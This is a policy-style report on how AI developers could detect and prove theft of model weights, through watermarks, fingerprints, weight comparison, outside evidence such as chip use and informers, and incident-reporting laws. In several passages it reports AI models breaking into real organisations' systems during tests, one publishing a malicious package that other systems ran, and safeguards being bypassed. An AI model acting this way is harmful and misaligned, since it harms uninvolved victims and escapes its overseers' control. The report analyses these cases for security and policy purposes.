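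Another natural fingerprint comes from the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the finding that language models remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. Developers shuffle their data, so an independently trained model should not remember the later examples in another developer's training order any better than the earlier ones. If a suspect model does, it probably descends from that developer's training run. The test can use either the suspect model's answers or text it has produced.

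### Watermarks in text

Software outside the weights usually adds the watermark to a model's text. As the model generates each word fragment, the software uses a secret key to select a "green" set of fragments and makes them slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text contains more green fragments than chance would explain. But a thief with the weights can run the model without this software, so *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that the developer has to build the pattern into the weights.

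OpenStamp, a method by Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), does this by altering the model's last layer, which gives each possible next fragment a score:

1. The developer uses a secret key to draw up several green lists.
2. It changes the last layer so that fragments on some of the lists get higher scores. The meaning of the text so far determines which lists count most.
3. Whoever runs the model gets text with slightly more of the favoured fragments.
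4. To test a text, the developer compares how likely each fragment is under the marked model and under the unmarked original, which it keeps secret. It then averages the results over the whole text.

Small differences in probability multiply across a text. If each of 200 fragments were 5% more likely under the marked model, the whole text would be about 17,000 times more likely (1.05²⁰⁰).

Bakshi and colleagues tested OpenStamp on samples of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, in which two models with 7 billion parameters continued existing passages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it recognised at least 99.5% of the samples that continued scientific papers and books. After another model paraphrased the samples, OpenStamp recognised 91% of those from one of the original models and 79% of those from the other, at a higher false-positive rate of 1%.

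These false-positive rates were measured on human writing. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a formal statistical test and that its usual value for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. To show that a text came from its own model and not a competitor's, a developer would first have to measure how often the detector flags text from competitors' models.

### Comparing the weights

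If the developer can get the suspect's files, it can compare the weights directly. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compares singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The method works in four steps:

1. Take matching matrices from the two models.
2. Calculate their singular values.
3. Put both sets on the same scale.
4. Average the squared differences between them. A small result suggests a common origin.

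An invented example with tiny matrices, which need no rescaling, shows why this works better than comparing the numbers one by one:

| Model | First row | Second row | Singular values | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Copy with its rows swapped | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Copy after further training | 3.1, 0 | 0, 0.9 | 3.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 |
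| Unrelated model | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2 and 2 | 1 |

In the paper's tests, the difference between Llama-2-7B and versions of it with further training was negligible, while unrelated models were far away.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods that use a model's internals with methods that use only its answers, testing them on 48 modified models descended from six families. The paper's own method, based on how a model internally represents refusals, identified the right family every time, as did two older methods that use weights or internal calculations. Chain & Hash succeeded in 58% of cases and another secret-prompt method in 52%.

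The 100% score has no false-positive rate to go with it, because the test only picked the closest of six families, and a model from a seventh family would also have a closest match. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) addresses this by calculating how often two independently trained models would look as similar as the pair in question. The paper leaves open whether exact error rates are possible in its most general setting. Its tests also can't show whether one model is a copy of the other or both come from a third, so two companies that had legally built on the same free model would look related.

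### Do marks survive changes to the model?

A thief may change a stolen model for ordinary reasons, such as making it better at a particular job. They might fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, or merge its weights with another model's. They could also use it for distillation, which means training another model to imitate its outputs.

In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe PROSE, a mark they designed with distillation in mind. They train a model to phrase its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics, using a private set of sentence structures. The developer then asks the suspect model 100 ordinary mathematics questions and counts how often those structures appear. The researchers set the threshold at 22, which they calculated should limit false positives to 1 in 1,000.

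| Method | After fine-tuning | After merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | Results conflict | Lost in an outside test | Lost |
| Nasery and colleagues' prompts | Over 60% of 8,192 prompts remained | 61% of 1,024 remained after an even mix, but about 10% when the marked model made up a fifth | Lost |
| SimPrint | Survived all 9 tests | Survived all 12 tests | No test reported |
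| PROSE | Survived all 4 tests | No test reported | Survived if at least 5% of the training examples were mathematical |

Chain & Hash did well in its designers' own fine-tuning tests, where getting two correct answers took at most 35 attempts in every setting but one, which took 270. But it survived only two of the four fine-tuning tests by Sun and colleagues, and *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased it completely. The researchers used different models and inserted the marks differently. Sun and colleagues also used matched training settings for every method they compared, which may have suited some methods better than others. Outside tests deserve more weight, because designers usually report the best results for their own method.

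Fine-tuning can weaken text watermarks, sometimes more for one kind of text than another. After one model was fine-tuned on instructions and answers, OpenStamp still recognised all of its news texts but only about 70% of its replies to instructions, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *OpenMarkX*, detection fell to 70% and later 37% as fine-tuning continued, even at a more lenient false-positive rate of 5%.

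Comparisons of weights and internal calculations generally survive fine-tuning better. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a similarity close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested, although some older weight-based methods gave clearly lower scores. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) finds that fingerprints taken from weights are typically weak after merging or distillation unless they were designed with these processes in mind. Distillation is the harder case because the new model can have entirely different weights.

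Some text watermarks pass from one model to another. According to the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a watermark can sometimes be detected in a model even if only 5% of its fine-tuning text carried it, with less than a one-in-a-million probability that the result is due to chance.

A mark that survives distillation may be poor evidence of theft. If the developer's public service uses the same marked model, a rival's model could acquire the mark by training on the service's answers. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of training on Claude's answers in this way. A trained response to a secret prompt, if distillation normally destroys it, would be better evidence that the weights were copied.

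Researchers tested Chain & Hash, SimPrint, Stemma, OpenStamp and PROSE on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Leading developers' models are much larger, and thieves may train a stolen copy much more heavily than the researchers trained their test models.

### What a private user withholds

Secret prompts and Stemma work only if the developer can query the suspect model. The papers generally assume that the thief will make this possible. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) supposes that the thief has the full weights and offers the model as a service. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), the thief also redistributes the model, and the owner starts querying only after identifying a suspect. If an intelligence agency uses a stolen model on an isolated network, the developer cannot query it.

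Comparing weights requires even more access. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a paper on image models, describes a judge or court examining both models' weights. A court might order a company to hand over its files, but someone would first have to make a credible accusation, and a foreign government could ignore the order.

Text watermarks come closest to letting a developer find an unknown thief, because the developer needs only published text to check for them. But someone who uses the stolen model privately may not publish any of its output.

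Searching all published text would also be difficult. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a million human-written documents would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and the developer would have to run its model on every document. If the developer's paying customers use the same marked model, the text they publish carries the same watermark as the thief's.

The developer could reduce this confusion by marking each copy differently. Nasery and colleagues propose giving every company that hosts a model its own set of secret prompts. The watermarking thesis describes rearranging the weights for each client without changing the model's answers. Either method could help show which cloud partner's copy had leaked, but the developer would need answers from the stolen model to use the first and the model's files to use the second.

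The thief may also have an unmarked version. OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original last layer for testing, and an intruder in the developer's network might find that layer or an earlier version of the whole model. A natural fingerprint or a comparison of weights might still identify such a copy.

### What marks can prove

Browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging, but no similar check prevents someone from running a model that has no mark or whose mark shows that it was stolen. Marks can therefore help a developer prove ownership of a suspected copy it has already found, but they do little to help it find copies.

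Even then, the developer has to show that it didn't invent the mark afterwards. With SimPrint, a dishonest claimant could put the 192 questions to someone else's model and then choose which answers stand for 0 and which for 1, so that the answers spell the claimant's name. Hong and colleagues prevent this by having the owner register a hash of the name and the secret settings with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the model. The hash reveals neither, but anyone can later use it to check that the owner hasn't changed them.

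Chain & Hash could benefit from the same precaution. Its hash stops a claimant from choosing the answers freely, but two matches out of ten are enough for a detection. At the calculated false-positive rate, about one set of questions in 22,000 would pass on an unmarked model by chance, so a claimant could keep generating sets until one passed. Russinovich and colleagues propose settling competing claims in favour of whoever can show their mark on the earliest public version. A developer whose unreleased model was stolen has no public version, so it would need a record of its secret questions dated before the theft.

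## What outside evidence could reveal a stolen model in use?

A developer can test a suspect model for fingerprints, but it first needs evidence that leads it to that model. This could be a copy posted online, an attack that a victim notices, the chips and electricity that the model uses, or information from informers and spies. A posted copy is the best evidence, but a thief who wants to keep the model secret won't post one. Attacks, chips and electricity can show that somebody has a capable model or a large data centre, but they rarely show whose model it is, though an informer, if there is one, could reveal that.

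### Copies that people posted openly

In 2022 someone leaked the model behind NovelAI, a service that generates stories and pictures. The owner, Anlatan, confirmed the leak by trying to get copies removed from public websites. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, publishes the takedown requests it receives. In one, Anlatan complained about a user whose pages linked to the leaked software and included some of its server code, and said it had now caught this user twice. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, quotes a similar complaint about the model's files. These requests are good evidence that the copies were genuine, because anyone who sends one has to claim the right to the files and is liable under US law for knowingly lying.

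Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, when Meta was giving the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. According to CyberScoop, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta would not tell The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they came from, and said only that some people had tried to get around its approval process. Matthew Di Ferrante, an outside researcher, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. He could do this because Meta had already given the official files to outsiders. If a thief posted a model that its developer had never released, only the developer could make that comparison.

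In January 2024 an unknown model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that people who tried it found it at least as good as the best model that the French developer Mistral had openly released, and that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one test. Some users guessed that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that the copy was quantised (Mistral had rounded the weights to make the files smaller) and watermarked. He didn't say whether the watermark had helped Mistral identify the customer.

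In all three cases, the public learned of the leak because anyone could download the files, so these cases are not evidence of how often thieves keep a model to themselves. The public record would contain the same three leaks whether nobody had ever done so or ten intelligence agencies had each done so without being caught. As of early December 2026, no developer or government is known to have confirmed that a thief copied the weights of a leading model and kept them private.

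### What an attack reveals to its victim

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through its security records, and it detected the intruder from several warning signs taken together. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, enough to reconstruct what the attacker did and which credentials it touched.

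Hugging Face still didn't know which model had carried out the attack. It thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model whose weights anyone can download. A stolen model could have left the same records.

The developer was OpenAI, which didn't know either. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how it made the connection:

1. On 17 July, the day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.
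2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI's staff about unusual activity inside its own research network. They had no reason yet to connect this with Hugging Face.
3. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's models had stored in an account with another company.
4. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also come across the same storage account, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, in its own investigation.

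The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the warning of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and was about what the models were doing in OpenAI's own network. OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier signs could have led it to respond sooner.

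If a thief had used a stolen copy of the same model to attack Hugging Face from private servers, Hugging Face would probably still have noticed the attack and logged the same kinds of actions. But OpenAI would have had no warning in its own network and no stored files to examine, and the server name in Hugging Face's records would not have been OpenAI's, so nobody would have had a reason to compare the two companies' records. The police might have traced the storage account to the thief, but to find out which model the thief was using, they would have had to search the thief's computers or get someone who knew to tell them.

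Microsoft had better evidence when it investigated the tokens forged in 2023, because only one key could have made their signatures. A command that lists the files on a server looks the same whichever model or person typed it. A watermark in the model's output might help if the attacker left long enough passages behind, but an attacker can avoid doing that.

An attack could also point to a particular model if no other model was capable of it, but this clue wouldn't be useful for long. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it expected many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

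Victims may also fail to notice an attack. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed. In the same episode, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The site's security software removed the package automatically, but Anthropic learned what had happened from its own records.

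The attacks on these two organisations show that a model can break into a company without the company or the model's developer knowing for weeks or months, though two organisations are too few to show how often victims miss such attacks. Anthropic could eventually tell the two organisations because it had run the models and kept the records. If a thief had run a stolen copy of Claude, those records would have been on the thief's computers.

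Hugging Face's investigation also showed how private a model's use can be. Hugging Face first sent the attacker's commands to commercial models, which refused much of the work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model from Zhipu, on its own servers. Anthropic's computers received even the requests that its models refused, whereas Zhipu received none of the attack data. The public knows that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 only because Hugging Face disclosed it.

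### How many chips would a thief need?

A model with no outside contact still needs chips and electricity. The invented trillion-parameter model described earlier can run on one server with eight chips, but two servers together leave much more memory for conversations. The estimates below assume that each user or agent (a copy of the model working on its own task) needs 10 gigabytes of memory, which holds 20,000 word fragments, or about 15,000 words, at half a megabyte per fragment. One server then has room for 10 users or agents at once, and two together have room for 120.

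If a ministry has 10,000 employees and one in twenty is using the model at the busiest moment, it needs five pairs of servers to handle those 500 users. A million agents would need about 8,300 pairs.

| Use of the model | Users or agents at once | Nvidia H200 chips | Power, excluding cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few analysts | 10 | 8 | 10 kilowatts |
| A ministry | 500 | 80 | 102 kilowatts |
| A very large group of agents | 1,000,000 | About 133,000 | 170 megawatts |

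These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. Agents that work on long tasks may need 100,000 fragments each, which would raise the last row to about 670,000 chips and 850 megawatts. Some models store their intermediate results much more compactly. If each fragment took up a tenth of the space, a million agents might fit on about 13,000 chips, although those chips might be too slow to run them all at full speed. Even with large errors, the million agents would still need far more chips than the ministry, because the estimate for them is more than a thousand times as high.

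### What power and sales records could show

Even the ministry would probably not stand out in an electricity company's records, because a large office building can easily use more than 102 kilowatts for its lighting, lifts and air conditioning. A data centre using 170 megawatts needs a major grid connection, and satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment. Outsiders could therefore find it, but it would look like one running its owner's own model. A thief that is already a large AI developer might switch some existing chips to the stolen model without building anything or using more power.

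Chip sales are no better as evidence of small-scale use. A buyer of 80 chips could be a university, a hospital group or a start-up. Sales records also miss smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, includes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If these chips were as powerful as those in the table, fewer than a third of them could run the million agents, and the ministry would need about one in every 5,600.

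### Location checks on chips

US lawmakers want to make smuggling easier to detect by requiring checks on where exported chips are. One way to check is to time a chip's reply to a signal. Suppose a computer in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets the reply a hundredth of a second later. Nothing travels faster than light, so the signal can have covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The chip also has to sign its reply with a key stored inside it, or another computer could answer in its place.

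The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would allow signals of this kind, inspections of buildings or statements from the companies that own the chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

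Even if the bill becomes law, the checks may not start soon. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of verifying whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Congress expected to publish the final text of the defence bill in December 2026, so the requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. A company that knew when inspectors were coming could move smuggled chips out beforehand.

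These checks would help enforce export rules, but they would not show what a chip is calculating. A thief could run stolen weights on legally bought chips in an approved building, and the chips would pass every check. The checks would not cover chips that China makes itself, and would not by themselves find the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled. Location checks could still help indirectly by making it harder for a thief in a restricted country to collect enough chips for large-scale use.

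### Informers and intercepted messages

People who know about a theft may talk about it. In 2026, a private online group used Mythos, an Anthropic model restricted to selected organisations, without permission, but did not copy its weights. According to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, members used the model through a contractor's system, and Bloomberg received screenshots and a live demonstration that supported their claims. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that system.

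A live demonstration is strong evidence because someone other than the thief can see the model's answers. An informer with access to a stolen model could also type in the developer's secret prompts. Matching answers would give the developer evidence it could check, rather than just a rumour. But the members of this group had sought out unreleased models as a hobby and were willing to show a journalist what they had found, while an intelligence officer has much stronger reasons to keep quiet.

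The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know what the model is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 1% chance of telling an outsider in any year, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance that at least one talks is about 18% in one year and 63% over five years. With 500 people, it is more than 99% in the first year. But a thief can keep the group small even if many people use the model. The engineers who assemble the model have to know what it is, but 500 users at a ministry may see only a chat window with an unfamiliar name.

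Spies could also intercept messages between those engineers. A message mentioning the developer's private name for the model would be a good clue. One containing the hash of a weight file would be better, because the developer could compare it with the hash of its own file. But careful engineers would discuss such things in person or on an isolated network.

Informers have exposed silent misuse before, but it can take years, as it did with the SIM card keys in Edward Snowden's documents.

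### A rival's sudden progress

A developer might suspect theft if a rival's models improved much faster than expected, but there could be other explanations. The rival may have hired well, bought more chips, or held back a model for a year before releasing it. It may also have built on weights that another company gave away, as Mistral did when it started from Meta's Llama 2 to train a model that later leaked.

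Distillation is another possible cause. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If one of these companies suddenly caught up with its American rivals, distillation would be an obvious explanation. It could also explain why the company's model sounded like one of its rivals' models.

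A sudden jump is weak evidence of theft, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have stolen a model, and 60% of those 50 make a sudden jump, compared with 20% of the others. Then 30 thieves and 190 innocent companies make a jump, so a company that makes one has only about a 14% chance of being a thief.

Other evidence can change this estimate considerably. Suppose an informer also accuses the company, and such an accusation is 20 times as likely if the company is guilty as if it is innocent. The chance of theft rises to about 76%. This assumes that the accusation has nothing to do with the jump. If the informer guessed from the jump that the company had stolen a model, the accusation adds no evidence.

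### Would large-scale use be noticed in time?

Large-scale use would probably attract attention eventually, because a million agents need a large data centre and people to run it, and their work should have visible results. A criminal group would find it especially hard to explain why it had 133,000 advanced chips, and it would probably have to sell something or attack someone to pay for them.

A large AI developer could hide its use of a stolen model much more easily, because it already has a legitimate reason to own the chips, use the electricity and employ the engineers. People also expect its models to improve. A state could hide its use by working through such a company. A state that wanted the model only to help ten analysts read intercepted messages would not need enough chips or people to attract attention.

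Evidence may also arrive too late. OpenAI needed nine days to connect its models to the attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July, even though it had run the models itself and the victim had gone public. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest break-in, even though it had complete records of what its models had done. An outsider without such records would probably take longer. A stolen model loses value as other developers catch up, so a thief who stays hidden for a year may already have gained most of the benefit.

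If the thief is one of those developers fear most, outside evidence is more likely to raise suspicion than to reveal the theft in time to prevent harm. Late discovery would still be useful if it led the developer to the weakness the thief exploited, since the same thief could otherwise use it to steal the next model.

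## Who would learn of a weight theft?

If a thief copies a model's weights and uses them in private, the developer and the thief may be the only people with evidence of the theft. Others then depend on the developer to notice and report it. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, and New York and Illinois will apply the same test from January 2027. A European code of practice gives developers five days to report stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt, but signing the code is voluntary.

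### How outsiders broke the news

A Chrome user in Iran posted the details of a forged Google certificate after DigiNotar had kept quiet for weeks. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, told the company about the intrusion into the department's mailboxes. A stranger's post on Hacker News drew attention to the certificates for 1.1.1.1. Hugging Face announced the break-in of July 2026 before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

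These outsiders all had their own evidence, such as a certificate or a server log. They could publish it without the permission of the company at fault, and others could use it to check the company's account.

Outsiders could learn much less about how Storm-0558 had obtained Microsoft's signing key, because any evidence of that theft was in Microsoft's own systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board depended on Microsoft to admit that it had never found the crash dump. A developer whose weights have been stolen could control what outsiders learn in the same way from the start.

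### What US law requires

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The United States still has no general federal duty for AI developers to disclose dangerous incidents (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That could include a theft of weights that has hurt nobody, but the company decides whether the theft is material, and the rule doesn't apply to private companies.

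California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that finds an intruder has copied its best model, but knows of no resulting death or injury, doesn't have to report the theft on that ground.

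The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone usually doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident.

A developer would also struggle to establish that the condition had been met, because it would have to connect an injury to its stolen model. Even Hugging Face's detailed logs did not show which model had attacked the company. If a thief used a stolen model to plan an attack, investigators might find the attacker without learning that a model was involved.

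The law also requires a report of harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible. But a frontier model must have played a part, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or by evading its developer's control. A theft by a person using ordinary hacking tools would not meet this condition. If a model copied itself out, a lawyer might argue that the developer had lost property worth over $1 billion, though the developer would still have the original.

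New York at first went further than California. According to the National Law Review, the version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. The amended *RAISE Act* replaced this with California's wording. It lets the office that runs the scheme consider additional reporting requirements, but it isn't clear whether the office could require reports of thefts that the definition leaves out.

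Illinois used the same wording in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | Same as California | Same as California | AI Act: an incident that leads to serious harm. Code: a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights |
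| Does theft without proven harm count? | No, with possible rare exceptions | No, with possible rare exceptions | No, with possible rare exceptions | AI Act: doubtful. Code: apparently yes |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
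| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred | AI Act: "without undue delay". Code: five days after the developer becomes aware |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
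| Does the public learn of it? | No right to see the report; anonymised summaries for the legislature and governor from 2027 | No right to see the report; anonymised summaries for state leaders from 2028 | No right to see the report; anonymised summaries for the legislature and governor by 2029 | No duty to publish it; EU confidentiality rules apply |

CalMatters (2025) points out that Californians can't obtain incident reports through public records requests. The state can pass the reports to legislators and the governor but may remove some details.

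### What the European code adds

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Models with systemic risk are broadly the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

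The Act defines a serious incident by its results, including death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A silent theft might count as harm to property, but the developer could argue that it still has its weights and they work as well as before.

Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, says that exfiltration occurs when the model itself or an unauthorised actor accesses the weights or transfers them out of secure storage. The definition doesn't require an injury or even a complete copy.

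A reluctant developer could still find reasons not to report. The code gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own, so the developer could argue that a theft without harm isn't a "serious incident". The five-day deadline applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, which better fits a model that hacks a company or copies itself out than one whose files an intruder steals. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves unanswered.

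The code names exfiltration, presumably to get developers to report it, so a cautious signatory would do so. It would then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved. Nobody can take back a stolen copy, but the code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm "if possible" and dealt with the related risks.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' attack on Hugging Face. They consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. The victim of that attack was another company, which had already announced the break-in. A quiet theft of weights might have no victim except the developer.

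### What a developer doesn't notice

Under all these rules, the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it. A developer with poor methods for detecting the copying may therefore stay silent without breaking any reporting rule.

Suppose thieves copy the weights of leading models 20 times, and developers notice five of the thefts, none of which has led to a known injury. If all five developers followed the European code, the AI Office would receive five reports, but the three states would probably receive none. California's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027. If it mentions no weight thefts, that will be very weak evidence that none took place.

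Signatories of the code also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). These measures might alert the developer to a leaked copy on a public website, but not to one on an isolated network.

The laws do put some pressure on developers to protect their weights. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers the security of its unreleased weights. A developer that promised to monitor outgoing traffic and didn't would break the law even if nobody had stolen anything. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can promise less.

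A developer that does discover a theft may prefer to keep it from customers and investors. California's law would often allow this, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that knew about the theft would therefore take a legal risk if it announced that its weights were safe.

An employee could still reveal the theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California and Illinois protect some whistleblowers, while New York's law has no such provision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the employee would first have to know about the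 theft, and a company that noticed suspicious access might tell only a few members of its security team.

### How browser makers make CAs report

CAs have to be much more open. When a CA issues a certificate improperly, browser makers require it to publish a report on what went wrong, why, and how it will prevent a repeat, even if there is no sign that anyone misused the certificate. Outsiders can then question the CA's account, as they did with Fina's, and may find mistakes that the CA missed.

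A browser maker can punish a CA by removing it from the list of trusted CAs, without going to court. Visitors to sites that use the CA's certificates then see warnings, so the sites have to find another supplier. Browser makers removed DigiNotar in September 2011, and it went bankrupt the same month. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large CA, citing repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve.

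By comparison, California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in that category. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small compared with the business a developer might lose by admitting a theft.

A stronger penalty alone would not make developers as open as CAs. A CA that hides a forged certificate risks someone finding it in the public logs, and browser makers can then punish both the mistake and the failure to report it. Outsiders have no such record to check for stolen weights. Without another way to discover concealment, a large fine for failing to report would mainly threaten developers whose employees reveal the theft.

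### Letting outsiders check

Of the three states, only Illinois will require independent audits, Davis Wright Tremaine notes. New York's original law included them, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

From 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois act must hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their published frameworks, including the parts on weight security. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, but it can stop the auditor from taking copies off its premises. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

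An auditor might notice that a developer had stopped reviewing its access logs, or find a suspicious entry that staff had overlooked. But the audit tests compliance with the framework, so a developer that followed every procedure it described could pass and still have lost its weights to a thief those procedures couldn't detect.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California needs better independent assessment and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For weight theft, the state could start by removing the injury condition. New York's original wording shows one way to do this.

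When the Commission published the European code in July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up a channel for whistleblowers inside companies that allowed anonymous communication. They also supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, since it would need staff to read and investigate the reports.

### Confidential reports and public ones

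There are good reasons to delay announcing some thefts. If a developer discloses the thief's method before fixing the weakness, other attackers can use it too. An announcement also warns the thief, who may destroy evidence or abandon accounts that investigators are watching. SB 53 therefore tells officials to consider risks to public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity before they pass on a report.

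The public also has less use for a quick warning about stolen weights than for one about a stolen key. Once browser makers knew about the forged certificates of 2011, they could block them, and users could update their software. Nobody can protect themselves by blocking a stolen model in the same way. A quick warning matters most to other developers, whom the same thief may be attacking, and to governments, which may be able to compare the report with intercepted messages.

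A confidential report can reach those governments without alerting the thief. California's officials may forward reports to the federal government, and New York's may send them to other government bodies. Sending details of developers' weaknesses to several offices is also risky, because anyone who broke into one of them could learn how to attack the developers.

Secrecy can also last longer than an investigation needs. Mozilla later regretted even its week of silence about the Comodo forgeries. The three state laws set no deadline for telling the public about a particular theft. A law could require a confidential report within days and a public notice some months later, with the technical details removed. Customers and investors could then judge how well the developer had protected its weights.
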